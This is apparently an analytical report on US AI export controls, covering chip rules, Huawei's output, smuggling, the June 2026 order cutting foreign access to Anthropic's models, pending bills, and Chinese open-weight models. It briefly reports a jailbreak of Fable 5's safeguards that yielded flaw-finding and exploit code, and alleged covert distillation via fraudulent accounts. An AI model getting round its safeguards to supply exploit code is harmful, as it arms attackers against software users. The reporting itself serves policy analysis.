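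The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided importing countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China remained shut out. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among chip analysts at the time, explains that the rule arose from worry about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips from cloud providers and using new data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until 18 months later.

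The Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on particular chips. In April 2025, it required a licence for the H20, of which China had already imported almost $18 billion worth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said that Washington would let sales resume. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

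In December 2025, Trump went further and approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. BIS would review each application individually, shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

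BIS released its latest rules, which cover chip rentals, on 16 November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best Nvidia chips but could apparently rent time on them in Singapore or Malaysia. Such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's compute in 2027, according to the Institute for Progress forecast.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has 15,832 units, which is its speed in trillions of 8-bit operations per second (1,979) multiplied by eight. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, less than 0.1% of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were renting abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*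 (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Separately, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence.

The rule may face legal problems. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought the extension was necessary, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. The government was also divided over the rule. In an unusual note, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted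 a less restrictive approach, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to what China can do without American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI estimates their total compute at 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6 per cent.

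A year earlier, McGuire, who favours the controls, had estimated about 4 per cent for 2026, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips. Both estimates draw on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they are not fully independent. The real gap is probably even wider, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else at the moment. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for each of its 2026 chips was likely to come from:

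| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only 16 per cent use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

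China's main memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that the company plans to begin making HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works. About 70 per cent of SK Hynix's output works, so SK Hynix gets nearly three times as much usable memory from the same amount of silicon.

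It is harder to say how much of Huawei's weakness the controls caused, because China was behind in chipmaking before 2022. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chip was more than ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. A teardown later found that the Chinese chip in the 2025 comparison, Huawei's Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had obtained largely by evading the controls. Its successor, the 950, relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and has a lower rated performance. Huawei may have chosen smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC can make them with less waste. Huawei still did best when it had foreign parts, which suggests that the controls do hold it back.

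### Smuggled chips

Many American chips reach China despite the limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China and three times what China got from all the H20s it imported before the April 2025 licence rule.

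Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had found around a quarter of the trade, and reached about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. It combined the two results but gave more weight to the first.

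The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 per cent and based its central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Both methods may count some of the same chips, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

Smuggling has thus weakened the controls considerably, but American chips are still scarce in China. At the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The Chinese government is responsible for some of that scarcity.

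### The self-reliance objection

Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, long argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In his view, Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, find faults in its chips and software, and help to fix them. Once those products are good enough, he argued, withholding American chips no longer gives Washington leverage. Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and Huang put its share at 50 per cent in May 2025. Investors also seem to agree with him. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November rules came out.

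The US loosened its limits by approving exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but a BIS official told Congress in July 2026 that very few had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips, and said China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

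Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large imports. An H200 has about the same rated computing power as an H100, so together these chips have roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. H200 sales are therefore low mostly because the Chinese government has chosen to give up a great deal of compute now to reduce its dependence on the United States later.

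McGuire thought Beijing had earlier blocked the H20 to persuade Washington to offer something better. Washington then did so, and Beijing still held back. It may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a long-term plan for self-reliance seems a likelier explanation. China's national AI plan had already named hardware as a weakness in 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. Selling more chips now would probably not make Beijing comfortable with depending on them, but it could help Chinese laboratories a great deal. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual chip production could provide until at least 2028.

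The objection is stronger over a longer period. CXMT was using about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, the memory advantage should fall to 11 times, but the advantage in compute per gigabyte should rise to nine times as Nvidia's chips improve, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. American leverage over memory is likely to fade within a few years. Leverage over advanced chipmaking should last longer, because Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

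Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but about as much compute as Stanford HAI counted in the whole world in 2026. The United States may therefore keep a large relative lead while losing the ability to stop China from building very powerful systems. That loss could matter more than the lead to anyone who hopes to use chips to influence how China handles dangerous AI.

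### What the controls have gained in governance

The stated aims of the controls concern military power and the American lead, so AI safety rules were never the main purpose. Officials have nonetheless claimed that the controls help with safety. Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries could talk about AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that China would hold such talks if it were ahead. He may be right, but the talks began while Washington was relaxing the controls, which weakens his case. It had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

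The talks have covered methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Both governments would benefit from these regardless of chip sales, so neither is clearly a Chinese concession. The Los Angeles Times reported that the talks had produced few tangible results by mid-November, and that the American position was that export controls were not up for negotiation in them. If the United States keeps to that position, it cannot offer looser controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety.

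The controls have been more negotiable in trade talks. In November 2025, after negotiations with China, BIS suspended for a year a new rule that extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. The clearest Chinese concession linked to the controls is therefore about minerals. China also used those minerals, which American industry could not easily replace, to limit how far Washington would go.

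The November 2026 rules strained that bargain just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, but the summit went ahead. Afterwards, Bessent announced an understanding that people would stay involved in military decisions made with AI. He did not credit the chip rules, and said the understanding had nothing to do with US-China competition. No Chinese commitment on AI safety or weapons can yet be traced to the controls.

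American technology made the controls possible, and Chinese companies could not have replaced Nvidia, TSMC and the Korean memory makers in four years whatever Washington did. But the United States had the same technological advantage when it restricted H20 sales in April 2025, reversed the restriction three months later and approved a much stronger chip in December. Policy choices in Washington and Beijing explain most of these changes, and Washington has used its leverage both to protect its technological lead and to pursue trade goals.

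The controls may have had more effect on the rules of third countries. Data centres that want American chips must now find out who ultimately owns their customers. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records would help American officials trace chips and give the Malaysian government a much better idea of who is using AI computing power on its territory.

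## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Claude models

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received a letter from Washington at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 and announced that night that it was switching off two of the world's most capable AI models everywhere. Washington needed only that letter, whereas limiting China's supply of chips had taken four years of rule-writing and the help of several allies.

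### From voluntary review to a compulsory licence

The letter grew out of worry about AI and hacking. In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few companies an early version of a model called Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of an executive order would have required government checks before any release. A later draft gave officials 90 days with each model, and President Trump abandoned it in May.

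The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to 30 days and made the scheme voluntary. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The same day, the White House wrote in a social media post quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

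OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give CAISI early access to test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But officials had until 1 August to design the new scheme, so it did not exist when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work.

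Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that this applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

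On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still working with the government on access for the other partners, including the foreign ones.

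### Why using a model had not counted as an export

Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a letter that also covered Canadians and Britons. The firm calls a licence requirement this broad on these grounds unprecedented.

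US export law treats showing controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", which can require a licence. In that case, as when a company sends software abroad, the foreigner receives the information or software itself. When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, they receive only an answer, and the model's weights stay on a server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

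Companies had relied on BIS's advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, was still pending in Congress. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had controlled models only through their weights. The November 2026 rule on renting chips later raised a similar question about BIS's authority.

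Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended before the courts had much time to settle the matter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that individual enforcement actions like this one can add up to a rule that nobody debated.

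### What is known about the reasons

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order was triggered when the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

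Other accounts of how the order came about are second-hand. Reddie writes that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Another account, which Hoefer traces to a single source, is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this. A third explanation is conjecture. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) finds it plausible that the government used export law as a way to stop Fable 5 for everyone. The suspicion comes partly from an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company sued.

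Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak mattered much. It reran the Amazon tests and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others who have the Amazon report can check it. If the finding is right, foreign hackers could still get the same help from a Chinese model despite the order.

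Whether that settles the matter depends on what a control is for. Hoefer distinguishes a test of incremental risk, based on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a test of capability, based only on whether the model can do something dangerous. Anthropic was arguing from incremental risk. The argument for the capability test is that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The test is also much easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the test could justify controlling almost all of them.

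In the end, Commerce seems to have cared most about the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government then lifted the controls, even though the model's underlying abilities had not changed.

### What Washington gained

Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, contribute staff and compute to joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and The Indian Express (2026) quoted, went a little further, mentioning cooperation on "releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

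The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the government picking customers. Companies could still decline to take part in the June scheme, but they now knew that Commerce might send them a letter if they declined.

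Policy since then has moved between pressure and persuasion. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord promising safety audits and outside evaluations, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December, the signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A paper on the website of France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, argues that Washington's approach now closely mirrors China's, with the state asserting control over its companies. The comparison fits the June letter better than the executive order, whose effect it overstates, because the order requests early access but does not require it.

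With this order, Washington used its strongest means of shaping AI rules, legal authority over a company, and met almost no obstacles. It needed no vote in Congress and no ally's consent, and there was no shipment for a smuggler to divert. The order mattered because of the quality of American technology, since few people abroad would have noticed the loss of a mediocre model. But Anthropic's lead was the same on 9 June, when anyone could use Fable 5, as on 12 June, when nobody could, and it was the government's choice to issue the order, make it so broad and then withdraw it.

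### Whether foreign users left

Foreign politicians reacted at once. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". A Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the cut-off showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too much on particular models. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

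*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt an AI model built on technology from the French company Mistral. He added that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American software company. Intelligence agencies rarely change suppliers in four days, so at least that decision was probably under way before the letter. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said it was getting much more interest from abroad, but it sells a competing product, and the interest may not lead to contracts.

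Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 governments funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them their own models or computing power. Many of these projects must predate June, so governments wanted independence before the order, which may have strengthened that wish. In the weeks after the letter, the response was mostly talk. The models came back before most governments could have bought a replacement, and users had alternatives in the meantime. AI Frontiers judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5 for most purposes and expected the economic harm to Europe to be modest.

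European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos and should secure access by contract, tied to data centre investment and backed by threats on trade. His plan looks more practical, at least for the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity, and that Mistral has "fallen far behind". American laboratories are so short of compute that in May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a competitor's. If Europe could offer them large data centres, it would have something to bargain with.

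### The cryptography findings

Early knowledge of new models became valuable to Washington again in December. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently on unreleased models, had each found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and kept their methods private.

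The NSA had already warned the public on 2 December and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He said questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that the British government agreed with the American view that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Britain kept its own timetable, under which the most important systems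 should switch by about 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching theirs in the first half of 2027.

No public order required the two companies to go to Washington first. They are American and already worked with US security agencies. Once they had informed the government, it could decide which allies to tell and how much to tell them. Britain benefited from a long intelligence partnership. Governments without one probably had little more than a warning that named no algorithm. The advantage is temporary, since a laboratory elsewhere may find the same weaknesses, and the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones. A lag of seven or eight months in general ability is only a rough guide to when that might happen.

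### Three bills in Congress

Both the June letter and the December disclosure depended on improvised arrangements. Three proposals in Congress would replace them with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as follows:

| Proposal | Who would check the models | What the government could do |
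|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, without which a developer could not release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

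Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that refused to comply (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). That version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in several areas. Trahan's revision of 19 November would keep stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu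 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the June executive order avoided requiring licences.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most power. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. This matters because a laboratory may use its strongest model for its own research months before selling it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated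 AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. METR's estimates of how fast models are improving suggest that models would be very different by then.

None of the three bills is law. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

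A law of this kind could spare allies some of what happened in June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that nationality became the issue largely because export law was the available tool. A power to stop a dangerous release would apply to all users alike and would not treat a French bank as a suspect. But officials in Washington would still make the decision, and the bank would be bound by it.

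### Control now, trust later

Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of internet traffic, makes the strongest case that such orders do more harm than good. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Europeans began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry thinks the Anthropic order repeats the mistake by treating allies as adversaries, and that it undermines the administration's plan to persuade other countries to adopt American AI.

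The Snowden case also gives a reason to doubt how much lost trust matters. Although distrust lasted, Europe's public administration came to rely heavily on American cloud services because good substitutes were scarce. AI models are easier to replace for now. AI Frontiers notes that Europe has not yet built them deeply into its public services or critical infrastructure, so a cautious government can still choose alternatives fairly easily. If trust does affect purchases, it will probably do so first where a sudden cut-off would be most dangerous, such as in defence, hospitals and power grids.

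Washington also gained less control than it seemed to. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off American companies, including those using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. A long ban would also have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from its best model, in an industry that relies heavily on foreign researchers. Both problems encouraged a quick settlement. If American companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could apply only to foreigners, which would make it easier to issue but more resented abroad.

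Kerry's claim is plausible, but the evidence from the weeks after the order supports only part of it. The order gave Washington earlier access to models and more control over who used them first, while the loss of trust showed up mainly in speeches and a few French contracts. The companies bear much of that loss, though they did not choose the policy. A government that wants a model no foreign official can switch off has few good choices. It can pay a domestic company, if there is one, for a weaker model, or download an open-weight model, the strongest of which are Chinese.

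## Chinese open-weight models in developing countries

On 16 July 2026, five weeks after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The announcement came as a large AI conference was opening in Shanghai. Demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscribers within days (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). On 27 July it published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, which meant Washington could not cut off access to the model. K3 came close to the best American models on several popular tests, though it did much worse at hacking.

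### The charge of distillation

American officials soon accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation. In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objected to covert use, and in February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

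By September, Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese laboratories, and its figures were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's operators held more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. They allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude set out its reasoning before answering, since a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's, about 300,000 times in ten days.

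Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, made a narrower charge in July, accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Stan (2026), in *White House*, also reported an accusation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. It is doubtful that copying Fable explains K3, because Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when Moonshot announced K3, and training a model of that size normally takes months. Anthropic's own evidence also points mostly to its older Opus models. In its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. Moonshot probably did train on Claude's outputs, but the evidence that it copied Fable is weak.

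China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt them. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the Americans were smearing Chinese companies, because it implies that distillation is normal practice in both countries.

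Opinions differ on how much distillation helped K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers saw no evidence for the American charge and credited K3's technical innovations. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's quality. However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 is much weaker in hacking and mathematics than its overall scores suggest, which could be a sign of distillation.

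The best evidence that distillation matters came later, when it became harder. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The safeguards didn't stop Z.AI entirely, since it released a smaller model that month.

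Americans also disagreed about what to do. Ball suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. For example, an official bulletin about possible hidden weaknesses could frighten banks into avoiding them. He later described this as a prediction. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off their access to the models.

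The administration decided to support open weights and ordinary distillation but treat covert distillation on an industrial scale as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September, American security agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. The November rule on renting chips may do more damage. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its foreign computing power.

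### Price, local hosting and the switch

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to K3 and $15 per million it generates. Fable costs $50 per million generated, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). K3's weights are free, but a government needs many computers to run them.

The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a site run with the computer maker Dell, lists a Dell server with eight Nvidia B300 chips as suitable hardware. In late November a B300 rented for about $7.19 an hour, so renting eight for a year would cost roughly $500,000. The same money would buy about 34 billion tokens of output from Moonshot, leaving aside the smaller charge for input. That is around 1,000 words per working day for each of 100,000 civil servants. A small ministry would therefore pay much more to run K3 itself than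 to buy access. It might still choose to run the model itself to keep tax or medical records inside the country.

Many users are better off with a smaller model. A university or start-up can download a small open-weight model, run it on modest equipment and train it further on local languages. With a closed model, the owner decides how much of this users can do.

Protection against being cut off from abroad became a much stronger selling point for open-weight models after June. A government that has already downloaded a model can keep using it even if Washington sanctions the developer, Beijing changes its policy or the developer goes bankrupt. But it still depends on others for improvements, and the equipment needed to run a large model is mostly American.

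K3's license also requires any business that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A national telecoms company offering K3 to local firms would almost certainly exceed that limit. Moonshot could not switch off the company's copy, but it could refuse to license the service.

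### How countries mix suppliers

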